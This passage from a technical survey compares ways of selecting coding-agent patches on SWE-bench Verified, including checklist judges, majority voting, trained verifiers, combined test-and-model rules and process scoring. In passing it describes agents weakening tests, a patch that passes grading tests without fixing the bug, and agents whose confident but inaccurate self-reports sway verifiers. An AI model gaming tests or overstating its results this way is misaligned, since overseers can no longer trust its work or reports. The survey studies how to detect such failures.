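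The checklist covers whether the edits are small and in the right place, whether they meet the issue's requirements, whether the patch avoids needless changes and cheating such as weakening tests, and whether the code is likely to behave properly when it runs. Each item has a weight from 1 to 3, and the judge marks it as met or not met. The patch's score is the weight of the items it meets divided by the total weight of all items. A patch that meets two items of weight 3 and one of weight 1, but misses one of weight 2, scores 7/9, or 0.78.

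Exploring the repository makes the checklist items more specific. For one change to a parser, a checklist written from the issue alone asked whether the patch handled the code for relational operators, while the agent's checklist named the method to add and the class it belonged in. Removing access to the repository lowered the resolve rate by 4.0 points for one generator and 1.4 for another.

The main experiment used sixteen attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task by two open models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the checklists, tests and reference patches, and GPT-5 was the judge. The table shows the resolve rate for each way of choosing a patch. The paper calls the LLM judge without a checklist a "patch classifier", although the judge had no special training for this experiment.

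| How the system chose | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Patch most similar to the others | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Generated tests | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a reference patch by Sonnet 4.5 | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| LLM judge without a checklist | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Checklist | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect selection | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Checklists closed 63% of the gap between random and perfect selection for Qwen3-32B, and 56% for Qwen3-Coder. Writing a checklist and grading sixteen patches cost $0.29 per issue, compared with $0.52 for generated tests.

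However, much of the benefit comes from Sonnet 4.5, which is a far stronger coding model than either generator. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, one attempt by Sonnet resolved 67.4% of the same benchmark's tasks. A developer with access to Sonnet would probably do better to submit Sonnet's patch than to have it write a checklist for a weaker model, even though a patch costs more (about $0.64 for each reference patch). When Qwen3-Coder wrote the checklists for its own patches, the resolve rate was about 45%, which is better than the 39.6% from random choice but worse than GPT-5 achieved without a checklist. The choice of grader mattered less. With Sonnet's checklists, the resolve rate ranged from 52.6% with GPT-5-mini to 55.0% with GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting.

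A specific checklist can reject correct patches that take a different approach. If an item names a class to change, a patch that fixes the bug elsewhere loses the point. Even the maintainers' own fixes averaged only 0.82 against Sonnet's checklists, losing points mainly for the location of the edits.

Some low scores for patches that pass the grading tests are reasonable. In one case, saving a figure with the plotting library Matplotlib crashed because the code passed a missing object to a function that needed it. A patch by Qwen3-32B avoided the crash by returning an empty box of size zero, which passed the grading tests but didn't fix the cause. In the paper, GPT-5 classified cases like this on a sample of 100 tasks. It rated 54% of the failed checklist items as useful objections, such as a missed cause or an untested edge case. It attributed the other 46% to faults in the checklist, including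 excessive detail and conflicts with the issue. These classifications come from another language model, so they are only a rough guide.

### Asking more judges

Taking a majority vote among several LLM judges, or among repeated judgments from one, can reduce mistakes if they are mostly random. But when a wrong patch convinces most judges, voting makes it more likely to be accepted than a single judgment would.

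Suppose 40% of attempts at a task are correct, and each judge accepts any correct patch with probability 95%. A majority of three judges accepts a patch with probability 3q² − 2q³, where q is the chance that one judge accepts it. The table compares wrong patches that each judge accepts 30% of the time with more convincing wrong patches that each judge accepts 70% of the time.

| | Wrong patches accepted, one judge | Wrong patches accepted, majority of three | Precision ceiling, one judge | Precision ceiling, majority of three |
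|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconvincing wrong patches | 30% | 22% | 68% | 75% |
| Convincing wrong patches | 70% | 78% | 48% | 46% |

Majority voting accepts 99% of correct patches in both cases. With convincing wrong patches, it raises true acceptances by a factor of 1.05 and false ones by a factor of 1.12, so a smaller share of the accepted patches is correct. Iyengar proved that, for a given task, majority voting lowers the precision ceiling exactly when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

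Iyengar tested this on MATH-500 mathematics problems and GPQA science questions, sending each call to one of eight LLM judges chosen at random. Neither set contains coding tasks, so the figures are only an example of what can happen, and we can't use them to predict the result for patches.

On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking the majority vote of nine judge calls instead of using one call raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. The precision ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, but its average hardly changed, and the extra calls changed the final success rate by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On GPQA, nine calls cut false acceptances by a quarter and raised true acceptances by 7%. The success rate rose by 1.2 points with 4 candidate answers, 3.3 with 16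 and 4.8 with 64.

Extra judge calls leave less of the budget for other uses. When each call used as much of the budget as a new answer, always making nine calls scored 3.8 points below the best allocation on GPQA, and always making one scored 2.6 points below it. The best allocation varied the number of calls with the budget.

Li found that all three LLM judges tested accepted wrong patches more often when the patches came from more capable agents, even after accounting for differences between the tasks. The judges assessed patches for 250 SWE-bench Verified issues from 35 submissions that all used the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. A follow-up with eight configurations of another agent, OpenHands, gave the same result, with a rank correlation between an agent's capability and the false-accept rate that averaged 0.94 across the judges. The gap between the true-accept and false-accept rates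 also narrowed as the agents improved.

Adding more judges may not help if they all become more lenient in this way. Correcting for their errors is also difficult. When Li used the old version's error rates to correct a judge's comparison of two versions, the comparison's error grew from 3.8 points to 19.5.

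## Training a model to score finished attempts

A developer with many graded attempts can train a verifier on them to tell successful attempts from failed ones, unlike a prompted judge, which gets no feedback on which of its verdicts were wrong.

### From graded attempts to a score

Most trained verifiers follow the recipe that Pan and colleagues used in 2024:

1. Run one or more coding agents many times on tasks with working test suites, avoiding the repositories in the benchmark.
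2. Run the grading tests on every patch and label each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. Turn each attempt into one long text containing the issue, the agent's thoughts and commands, the results of those commands and the final patch. End with the question of whether the agent resolved the request.
4. Fine-tune a language model to answer YES for the successes and NO for the failures.
5. For a new attempt, read the probabilities that the model assigns to the two answers. The score is P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).

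If the model gives YES a probability of 0.60 and NO a probability of 0.20, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.75. The system submits the patch with the highest score. Exact ties are rare because the score can take any value between 0 and 1.

Jain and colleagues trained a verifier this way, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 5,700 attempts, half of them successful. Some attempts came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the rest from their own 32-billion-parameter agent, whose patches the verifier would later rank. When the verifier chose among 26 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task, the chosen patches solved 42.8% of the tasks. This closed 28% of the gap between the single-attempt success rate and coverage, while their generated tests closed 31% on the same patches.

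The team behind the open-source agent OpenHands used a different training objective. Wang (2025), in *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*, describes a critic built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that outputs a number instead of YES or NO. It learns a target value for every action in an attempt. The last action's target is 1 if the patch passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't, and each earlier target is 0.99 times the next one:

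r_t = 0.99 × r_(t+1).

The first action in a successful 50-action attempt therefore has a target of 0.99^49, or about 0.61. Every action in a failed attempt has a target of 0, even the sensible ones. The target for a finished attempt is the same as in the YES/NO recipe, but the critic can also score an attempt that is still running.

With five attempts per task, the critic raised the resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified from 60.6% to 66.4%, a gain of 29 tasks. Wang found the critic more effective than prompting an existing model to rank the attempts.

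### Verifiers that choose equally well but score differently

Best@k depends only on which attempt gets the top score. Two verifiers can therefore have the same best@k even if one of them scores the other attempts badly, as in this invented example:

| Attempt | Result | Verifier X | Verifier Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | correct | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.1 | 0.6 |

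The system submits attempt 1 with either verifier. But X scores both correct attempts above both wrong ones, while Y scores the correct attempt higher in only two of the four correct–wrong pairs. The AUC is the share of these pairs in which the correct attempt scores higher, so it is 1 for X and 0.5 for Y. If the system accepted every patch that scored above 0.5, it would make no mistakes with X, but with Y it would accept both wrong patches and reject a correct one.

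A verifier is well calibrated if about 70% of the attempts it scores at 0.7 are correct. Halving all its scores would ruin its calibration without changing how it ranks the attempts. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts attempts into ten bands by score. It then averages the gap between each band's average score and its share of correct attempts, weighting each band by its number of attempts.

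*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compares two verifiers that improved the resolve rate by similar amounts but differed in AUC and calibration. Shum and colleagues trained each on 20,000 attempts. One training set mixed several generators and task collections, with two successes for every failure. The other contained only Claude Sonnet 4's attempts on a single collection, with four failures for every success. The mixed-data verifier improved the resolve rate by 4.7 points and the Claude-only verifier by 4.5, but their AUCs were 0.764 and 0.669, and their calibration errors were 0.077 and 0.210.

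The difference mattered when the scores served as rewards for training a coding agent. The agent improved steadily with the mixed-data verifier, but training became unstable and collapsed with the Claude-only one. The verifiers differed in both AUC and calibration, so the experiment can't separate the effect of one from the other. A system needs calibrated scores if it treats them as probabilities, for instance to decide whether a patch is safe enough to submit at all, but not if it simply submits the top-scoring patch.

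### SWE-RM against earlier verifiers

The final SWE-RM model has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. Shum and colleagues collected over 400,000 attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, Qwen3-Coder-Max and Claude Sonnet 4, and kept about 100,000 from roughly 170 repositories. They dropped tasks that no attempt had solved, because these often had unfair tests or vague descriptions. They labelled the remaining attempts with the fail-to-pass tests, so some patches that fixed the issue but broke something else may have counted as successes.

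The table shows resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified with 32 attempts to choose from. The DeepSWE tests and verifier are improved versions of the ones from R2E-Gym.

| How the system chose | OpenHands-LM-32B | Qwen3-Coder-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 37.2% | 51.6% | 67.0% |
| Agentless tests | 42.4% | 52.6% | 65.0% |
| SWE-Gym verifier | 41.6% | 51.2% | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE tests | 44.2% | 54.6% | 67.6% |
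| DeepSWE verifier | 44.6% | 53.2% | 66.2% |
| SWE-RM | 48.8% | 62.0% | 74.6% |

When either of the older trained verifiers chose among attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, the results were worse than with a single attempt, although both verifiers had improved results for the weaker OpenHands-LM-32B. A verifier's published gain on one generator therefore doesn't guarantee a gain on a stronger one. SWE-RM had an advantage because it was trained on attempts by both Qwen3-Coder models. But it also improved results for OpenHands-LM-32B by 11.6 points, even though none of its training data came from that model.

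AUC would not have predicted these results. On Qwen3-Coder-Flash, the SWE-Gym verifier's AUC was 0.776 and SWE-RM's was 0.783, yet SWE-RM resolved 10.8 points more. One likely reason is that Shum and colleagues calculated AUC over all 16,000 attempts at 500 tasks, so a verifier can also raise its AUC by scoring attempts at easy tasks higher, as in Iyengar's data. Another is that a few wrong attempts with extremely high scores barely change the AUC but can be the top-scored of 32 candidates on many tasks.

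### Context length

Much of SWE-RM's advantage comes from being able to read whole attempts. A language model has a context limit, the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once, and an attempt that exceeds the verifier's limit gets no score and can't win. Shum and colleagues varied this limit. The resolve rates suggest that the attempts came from Qwen3-Coder-Max:

| Context limit (tokens) | Attempts the verifier could score | Resolve rate |
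|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.5% | 66.8% |
| 32,000 | 12.5% | 67.4% |
| 64,000 | 88.3% | 70.6% |
| 128,000 | 99.5% | 73.0% |
| 256,000 | 100% | 74.4% |

With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the new verifier was barely better than a single attempt. The SWE-Gym verifier has the same limit, which may explain much of its poor result on this generator. Length can't fully explain the DeepSWE verifier's poor result, because that verifier has a limit of 76,000 tokens and still did worse than a single attempt.

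The last row also gives a rough idea of the noise in these experiments. Doubling the limit from 128,000 tokens made only another 0.5% of attempts scorable, but the resolve rate rose by 1.4 points, or seven tasks, some of which may be due to chance.

A long context is practical because the verifier writes only one token. Shum and colleagues estimate that a limit of 256,000 tokens takes about twice the GPU memory of a limit of 32,000, and that two A100 GPUs are enough to run the model. Before running any verifier, a developer can count how many stored attempts exceed its context limit.

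### How much training data, and from which agents

Shum and colleagues also trained verifiers on between 500 and 100,000 attempts. Verifiers trained on fewer than about 5,000 could get worse as the number of candidates grew. The researchers attribute this to larger pools being more likely to contain an attempt unlike anything in the training data, since a single undeserved high score can make the verifier select a failed attempt. Verifiers trained on more than 20,000 attempts generally improved with more candidates. The SWE-Gym verifier had 2,636 training examples and the R2E-Gym verifier had 5,700, so both were near the low end of the range.

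Beyond 25,000 examples, selection improved only slightly, but calibration error fell from 0.137 at 25,000 examples to 0.067 at 100,000. More data did not always reduce the error, which rose from 0.158 at 2,000 examples to 0.232 at 5,000.

The evidence for a particular mix of data is weaker. Shum and colleagues compared training on attempts by the same model that the verifier would later judge, attempts by Claude Sonnet 4, and a mixture of the two:

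| Training attempts | AUC, Flash | Resolve rate, Flash | AUC, Max | Resolve rate, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.785 | 58.6% | 0.727 | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.778 | 58.2% | 0.728 | 70.6% |
| Mixture | 0.804 | 59.6% | 0.751 | 70.2% |

The mixture had the best AUC for both generators. For selection, it was the best of the three on Flash and the worst on Max, but the differences were at most seven of 500 tasks. A developer who only wants to rank patches has little reason to prefer one option over another. Attempts from other models are at least useful when the developer's own agent hasn't produced enough.

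The ratio of successes to failures in the training data mainly affected calibration. On attempts by Max, the calibration error was 0.121 with two successes per failure and 0.541 with eight failures per success, while the resolve rate hardly changed (71.0% and 70.6%). A model trained mostly on failures probably scores a strong agent's attempts too low because most of the attempts it was trained on failed. If so, a verifier can also become miscalibrated when an agent upgrade raises the solve rate.

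The choice of task collection changed the resolve rate by up to three points. SWE-rebench, which draws on over 1,400 repositories, was the best single source for both generators. Adding SWE-smith and SWE-Gym to it left both resolve rates unchanged, at 61.2% for Flash and 71.8% for Max.

### Predicting the test results before the verdict

A YES/NO verifier has to judge a long attempt in a single step. *SWE-World* instead trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason about the patch, write a simulated test report, and then give a verdict of 0 or 1. To create examples of this reasoning, the researchers gave a larger model the real test results and had it write an argument that reached those results without mentioning them. To choose among patches, the system averages three verdicts on each.

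With eight attempts per task, this verifier reached the 68.2% mentioned earlier, nearly nine points higher than verifiers from R2E-Gym and OpenHands choosing from the same attempts. *SWE-World* attributes the difference to its verifier's explicit reasoning about how the code runs.

However, the comparison is uneven because the prompt for *SWE-World*'s verifier includes the maintainers' fix and the grading tests, along with an analysis of the bug by a model that had seen both. The other two verifiers score the agent's trajectory without this information, as any system working on a new issue must. The 68.2% was therefore obtained by predicting the outcome of known tests without running them, and doesn't show what a verifier can achieve when the tests are hidden.

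Even with the fix and the tests in its prompt, the verifier judged only 75.4% of attempts correctly in a separate evaluation. It accepted 77% of the correct patches, and the reported precision implies that it accepted about 27% of the wrong ones. GLM-4.7, a general-purpose model prompted with the same kind of information, judged 76.8% of attempts correctly.

Reasoning before writing the test report raised accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2% with 4,000 training examples. Both versions in that comparison wrote a report, so the value of the report itself is unknown. The same approach might help a verifier that sees only the issue and the attempt, but that verifier would first have to work out what the hidden tests check.

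### The remaining gap to coverage

In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested openly available verifiers on newer agents. They made 32 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task with three sizes of their SWE-Hero agent and used four verifiers to choose among the attempts. Two of the verifiers come from SWE-Lego, another project that trains coding agents.

| | SWE-Hero-7B | SWE-Hero-14B | SWE-Hero-32B |
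|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempt | 50.0% | 57.4% | 60.1% |
| OpenHands verifier, 32B | 52.9% | 62.0% | 63.8% |
| R2E-Gym verifier, 14B | 55.9% | 62.6% | 63.8% |
| SWE-Lego verifier, 8B | 57.9% | 60.6% | 64.6% |
| SWE-Lego verifier, 30B | 57.9% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| Coverage | 76.0% | 78.4% | 79.8% |

Every verifier helped, but none was best for all three agents. The larger SWE-Lego verifier was no better overall than the smaller one. For each agent, the best verifier closed 23% to 30% of the gap between the average attempt and coverage. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5, without special training, closed 39% of the gap by judging summaries of its own sixteen attempts, although the tasks with room for improvement were not the same.

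Ludwig and colleagues found that the selected patches fell up to 15 points short of coverage with 16 attempts, and that the shortfall kept growing with more. With 32 attempts, the best verifier for each agent was 15 to 18 points short. The shortfall can grow without the verifier getting worse. A verifier that always closed a quarter of the gap between the average attempt and coverage would still fall further behind as coverage rose. The tasks that later attempts add to coverage are also mainly hard ones, on which the verifier may have to pick the one correct patch out of 32.

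The comparison did not include SWE-RM, which raised Qwen3-Coder-Flash's score by 10.4 points. The best verifier in the table raised the score of SWE-Hero-7B, which has a similar single-attempt rate, by 7.9 points. This suggests better training data and longer contexts could recover some of the missing points, but confirming it would require testing SWE-RM on the same attempts as the other verifiers.

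### What a verifier learns from the trajectory

A trained verifier learns any pattern that separates successes from failures in its training data, even one unrelated to whether the code is correct. If successful attempts usually end with a confident summary and failed ones often run out of steps, the verifier can use the summary to tell them apart. The summary doesn't help it choose among attempts that all end with one.

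Jain and colleagues tested which parts of an attempt their verifier relied on by training versions of it with parts of the input removed. Accuracy here is the share of attempts that the verifier classified correctly.

| Input | Accuracy | Resolve rate, 26 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full trajectory | 71.82% | 42.8% |
| Patch and trajectory without the agent's thoughts | 68.77% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.01% | 37.6% |

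They also measured which passages the verifier gave the most attention (the weight a language model gives to each part of its input) when it wrongly answered YES. One case was an incorrect patch for a sympy issue, in which the code called an `inverse()` method that permutations don't have. The two passages with the most attention were both remarks by the agent. One listed its achievements, including that it had "ensured edge cases are handled", and the other began "Great! The fix works."

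Jain and colleagues conclude that the verifier relies on signs such as the agent's tone instead of the technical merits of the patch. The sympy case fits that explanation but is weak evidence for it, because a passage can receive a lot of attention without changing the answer. Deleting the two remarks and scoring the attempt again would test the explanation more directly.

The input experiment supports a more favourable view of the trajectory. Removing the agent's thoughts lowered the resolve rate by 1.4 points, or seven tasks. Removing the rest of the trajectory as well lowered it by another 3.8 points, or nineteen tasks. Most of the trajectory's value for selection therefore seems to come from the agent's commands and their results. These provide evidence about the patch, including the code around the edited lines, which a diff mostly leaves out, and the output of any tests the agent ran.

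The thoughts mattered more for accuracy, where removing them caused 3.05 of the 3.81 points lost. This may be because an agent's remarks partly reflect how hard the task is. An agent that sounds puzzled is probably working on a difficult issue, which helps to predict failure but not to choose between two attempts in which the agent sounds equally puzzled.

Command output can mislead a verifier too. In the sympy case, the agent's own script tried the new code on two groups and printed "SUCCESS" for each. The output was genuine, but the script checked only that the code could create the objects, not whether they were correct. A verifier therefore has to judge how demanding the agent's tests were as well as whether they passed. Running independent tests on the patch can help, and Jain and colleagues got their best results by combining test results with the verifier's scores.

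A developer who worries that the agent's persuasive remarks will sway the verifier can train it without them. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, this led to seven fewer solved tasks out of 500, a small loss if the next version of the agent is likely to write more confident summaries. Showing the verifier only the patch led to 26 fewer solved tasks, and it also discards the evidence from the agent's commands.

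## Combining test results with model scores

Tests and models tend to make different mistakes. Tests often leave several patches tied. A model can nearly always rank them, but a confident-sounding agent can bias its ranking. A system that uses both can reject patches that fail tests and use the model to choose among the rest.

Ties remain common with recent agents. In *Kozuchi Agent*, Bahrami, Kimura and colleagues (2026) ran an agent eight times on each SWE-bench Verified task, using the open model Qwen3.5-27B. Each run produced a patch and tests, and the system ran all the tests on every patch. On 304 of 495 tasks, at least two different patches tied for the top score, and the system submitted the shortest of them. It resolved 376 tasks, compared with about 338 for an average run and 408 for a perfect selector. Many of the ties did no harm, because all eight runs had solved 234 of the tasks.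 But a model that broke the other ties well might recover some of the 32 tasks that the system missed and a perfect selector would have resolved.

The value of a second signal depends on whether it catches wrong patches that the first one misses. Suppose 40% of attempts at a task are correct, and the system accepts a patch only if both the tests and the model do:

| Accepted by | Correct patches accepted | Wrong patches accepted | Precision ceiling |
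|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 90% | 30% | 67% |
| Model | 80% | 40% | 57% |
| Both, with independent mistakes | 72% | 12% | 80% |
| Both, with mostly shared mistakes | 72% | 24% | 67% |

In the last row, the model accepts 80% of the wrong patches that pass the tests. Adding the model then leaves the ceiling unchanged and causes more correct patches to be rejected. Shared mistakes are likely when the issue leaves out a requirement, as in the Caddy task.

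### R2E-Gym's rule

The hybrid verifier that Jain and colleagues built for R2E-Gym uses a trained verifier's score twice, once as a filter and once to break ties:

1. Score every attempt with the trained verifier and keep the n highest.
2. Run the regression tests on those n patches and drop any patch that passes fewer than the best of them.
3. Run the generated tests on the remaining patches. Add the number of tests each one passes to its model score, and submit the patch with the highest total.

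The model score lies between 0 and 1 and each test counts for a full point, so in step 3 the model can only decide between patches that pass the same number of tests. Here is an invented example with n = 3 and ten generated tests, in which all five patches pass the regression tests:

| Patch | Model score | Generated tests passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | 6 | 6.91 |
| B | 0.84 | 8 | 8.84 |
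| C | 0.62 | 8 | 8.62 |
| D | 0.40 | 9 | dropped in step 1 |
| E | 0.15 | 3 | dropped in step 1 |

The model alone would submit A, and the tests alone would submit D. The combined rule submits B, which does well on both.

If B is correct and D is wrong, a single toxic test (one that a wrong patch passes and every correct patch fails) could explain D's lead. Without that test, D would tie with B and C on eight, and B would win on model score. The filter removes D before the toxic test can count in its favour.

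But the filter can also discard a correct patch. If D is the only correct patch and the model gave it a low score because the agent sounded unsure, the filter may drop it, and later tests can't select it. A smaller n gives the model's scores more influence over the final choice. In the example, the system submits A with n = 1, B with n = 2 or 3, and D with n = 4 or 5. A developer can compare values of n on the stored attempts from a pilot.

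The order of the first two steps also matters. Under the tests-only rule, a patch scores zero unless it matches the best regression result among all the candidates. If only a patch outside the top n achieved that result, every patch in the top n would score zero and the generated tests would have no effect. Jain and colleagues avoid this by applying the model's filter first and comparing regression results only among the patches that remain.

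### How much each part adds

With 26 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task, the combined rule resolved 51.0% of tasks, while either signal alone levelled off at about 43%. The table also shows what happened when Jain and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the rule:

| How the system chose | Resolve rate |
|---|---|
| Model score alone | 42.8% |
| Regression and generated tests alone | 43.7% |
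| Combined rule with regression tests only | 47.4% |
| Combined rule with Agentless's generated tests | 48.8% |
| Combined rule without the top-n filter | 49.8% |
| Full combined rule | 51.0% |

The full rule closed 55% of the gap between a single attempt and coverage, compared with about 30% for either signal alone. More than half of its gain over the model score came from regression tests, which the repository already contains, and generated tests added another 3.6 points, or 18 tasks. A developer who has only a trained verifier could therefore start by adding regression tests.

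The evidence for the top-n filter is weaker. Removing it lowered performance by 1.2 points, or six tasks, which could be chance. Jain and colleagues think the filter helps by limiting the damage from toxic tests, but the ablation doesn't show which tasks the filter helped solve or whether toxic tests had affected them.

The combination also worked with a stronger agent. Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) applied it to DeepSWE-Preview, which resolved 42.2% of tasks with one attempt. Choosing among sixteen attempts raised this to 59%, closing 58% of the gap to the 71.0% coverage. Tests and the trained verifier each added more than ten points on their own, but combining them did significantly better. Allowing longer attempts by raising the context limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens helped much less, adding at most two points.

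A better verifier model still helps when tests are available. Han and colleagues generated sixteen new attempts per task with R2E-Gym's agent and ran the combined workflow with different trained verifiers. The resolve rate was 46.6% with R2E-Gym's own verifier and 49.7% with the one published for DeepSWE-Preview, a difference of about sixteen tasks. On attempts by DeepSWE-Preview, the same change raised the rate by only 1.3 points.

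A system can also combine the signals into one score instead of applying them in sequence. In *PhoenixRepair* (2026), an agent ranks patches by a weighted combination of the share of regression tests each patch passes and an agent's assessment of the tests written during the attempt. It then keeps the top half of the patches.

In the five-patch example, an equally weighted average of the model score and the share of generated tests passed would give B 0.82, A 0.76 and D 0.65. This again selects B, and it keeps D as a candidate until the final choice. With averaging, however, someone has to choose the weights, and a poorly calibrated model score could outweigh several failed tests.

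### Tests first, then an agent

CodeMonkeys, which Ehrlich and colleagues released in January 2025, reverses the order. Tests narrow the field, and a model makes the final choice:

1. Each of ten attempts produces a patch and a script that tries to reproduce the issue. The system runs all ten scripts on all ten patches.
2. It keeps the three patches that pass the most scripts, preferring shorter patches in a tie.
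3. A selection agent reads the issue, the three patches, the files they edit and the script from the leading attempt. It then writes a new test meant to tell the patches apart.
4. The system runs this test on the original code and on each patch. After reading the results, the agent either writes another test or chooses a patch, within a limit of ten rounds.

The selection agent's test can target the differences among the three patches, unlike tests written in advance. If the first test doesn't distinguish between them, or fails because of its own bug, the agent can try again.

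Ehrlich and colleagues compared several ways of choosing among the same patches from SWE-bench Verified:

| How the system chose | Resolve rate |
|---|---|
| At random | 45.8% |
| Model reads all ten patches | 52.0% |
| Most generated tests passed | 53.0% |
| Model reads the top three from the test vote | 55.6% |
| Selection agent tests the top three | 57.4% |
| Perfect selection | 69.8% |

The model did worse than the test vote when it read all ten patches, but better when the vote first reduced them to three. Letting the model write and run tests added another 1.8 points, or nine tasks.

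The whole run cost $2,291.90, or about $4.58 per issue. Selection cost $131.95, which is about 26 cents per issue and 5.8% of the total. This excludes the $440 spent on drafting the reproduction scripts, which also helped the agents write their patches. Including that amount would raise selection's share to a quarter of the total. Generating the patches accounted for about 60%.

CodeMonkeys did not use the repositories' existing tests, though Ehrlich and colleagues list doing so as a possible improvement. R2E-Gym's results suggest this could be worthwhile, although its model score came from a trained verifier rather than an agent that runs tests. No experiment has compared the two orders on the same patches. Either order discards any correct patch that fails the first filter, so the more reliable signal for a particular generator should probably come first, unless it costs much more to run.

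The selection agent also worked on patches from different systems. Ehrlich and colleagues combined CodeMonkeys' chosen patches with those of the four leading SWE-bench Verified submissions at the time. They skipped the test vote because there were only five patches per task. The agent's choices resolved 66.2% of tasks, compared with 62.8% for the best single submission. Random choice would have resolved 60.9% and perfect choice 80.8%, so the agent closed only 27% of the gap between them, compared with 48% on CodeMonkeys' own patches, possibly because most of these patches had already passed another system's checks, which would make the remaining mistakes harder to spot.

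### Cheaper filtering with LatentSift

Filtering with a trained verifier uses many tokens because the verifier has to read every attempt in full. In the workflow published for DeepSWE-Preview, it reads all sixteen attempts and keeps half. Regression tests and generated tests then reduce the number further, and the workflow uses the stored verifier scores to choose among the remaining attempts. Han and colleagues found that this selection process used about 1,035,000 tokens per task, more than the roughly 850,000 needed to generate the attempts. The verifier's reading accounted for about 80% of the selection tokens.

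Their own method, LatentSift (September 2026), replaces that reading with information that the generator has already computed. As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. LatentSift saves these states while the agent works and compares them with states from earlier attempts:

1. Before deployment, it stores the states from 1,383 successful and 1,383 failed attempts at training tasks. It keeps separate records for the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and the results that came back.
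2. For each step of a new attempt, it averages the states within each of these three kinds of text. It then finds the closest stored state from a success and the closest from a failure. The step gets a positive score if the success is closer.
3. It averages the scores over the attempt, giving later steps more weight, and ranks the candidates separately for each kind of text. An attempt's distance score is the lowest of its three ranks. If the ranks are 0.67, 1.00 and 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, the score is 0.33.
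4. A small scoring model, trained on the same stored attempts, provides another ranking. LatentSift averages the two results and keeps the top half of the candidates.

The only other change is that the trained verifier reads just the attempts that survive the tests, about four per task instead of sixteen. The table compares the two workflows with sixteen attempts per task. CWM is another open coding model, for which Han and colleagues had to train a verifier.

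| Generator | Resolve rate, original | Resolve rate, LatentSift | Tokens per task, original | Tokens per task, LatentSift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-Preview | 59.3% | 60.1% | 1,035,000 | 392,000 |
| R2E-Gym, 32B | 46.6% | 47.7% | 600,000 | 305,000 |
| CWM | 54.2% | 54.2% | 930,000 | 467,000 |
| R2E-Gym, 14B | 43.3% | 43.0% | 575,000 | 291,000 |

LatentSift cut verification tokens by 49% to 62%, while resolve rates changed by at most 1.2 points. The results are therefore stronger evidence that it uses far fewer tokens at similar accuracy than that it selects better patches. Most of the remaining tokens in the R2E-Gym and DeepSWE-Preview workflows go to writing tests.

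Han and colleagues also measured how often each filter kept at least one correct patch on tasks that had one. For DeepSWE-Preview, LatentSift kept one on 97.7% of these tasks, the trained verifier on 97.4% and a random filter on 93.2%. The random filter does well because many tasks have several correct patches among the sixteen. It would be more likely to discard every correct patch on tasks with only one.

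A much simpler filter, which keeps the attempts with the fewest steps, did nearly as well as LatentSift on one agent. It led to a resolve rate of 47.6% with R2E-Gym's 32-billion-parameter model, 0.1 points below LatentSift, and 58.4% with DeepSWE-Preview, 1.7 points below. Counting steps needs no stored states or training, so it is worth trying first.

LatentSift works only if the developer can read the generator's hidden states, which rules out most models available only through a commercial service. Another way to save tokens is to run the tests before the trained verifier, so that the verifier reads only the patches that tie for first place. The system writes its tests once per task, so running them on sixteen patches instead of eight takes more computing time but no more tokens. This procedure is R2E-Gym's rule without the top-n filter. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, it resolved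 49.8% of tasks, compared with 51.0% for the full rule.

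## Scoring steps while the agent is still working

All the selection methods described so far evaluate an attempt only after it has finished, so the agent runs every step, including those that follow from an early mistake. A process reward model scores the attempt while it is in progress, early enough to change what the agent does next.

Errors accumulate over a long attempt. An agent that makes the right decision 95% of the time gets through forty steps without a mistake 13% of the time. Real agents recover from many of their mistakes, but *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that these corrections are mostly local. An agent that opens an unhelpful file usually goes on to open a better one, but it rarely abandons a wrong theory of what causes the bug.

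### Agents that overwrite their own correct code

Capable agents often fail even after finding the right code to edit. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16,758 attempts by seven models and three agents with the reference fixes. In 60–69% of the five most capable models' failures on SWE-bench Verified with SWE-agent and OpenHands, the model had edited at least half of the functions the maintainers changed.

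The researchers sorted 914 failures of this kind, all from SWE-agent. In 39.7% of them, the agent had abandoned or damaged its own earlier work. In 266 cases, it edited the right file at least three times, but none of those edits survived in the final patch. In another 97, it made an edit that shared more than half of its tokens with the maintainers' fix, then later overwrote or broke that edit.

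In five of those 97 cases, the earlier edit was identical to the maintainers' fix, and all five passed the grading tests when the researchers submitted them. These are the only confirmed losses of a correct patch. An edit that shares half its tokens with the right answer can still be wrong, and many of the 266 attempts may never have contained a working version.

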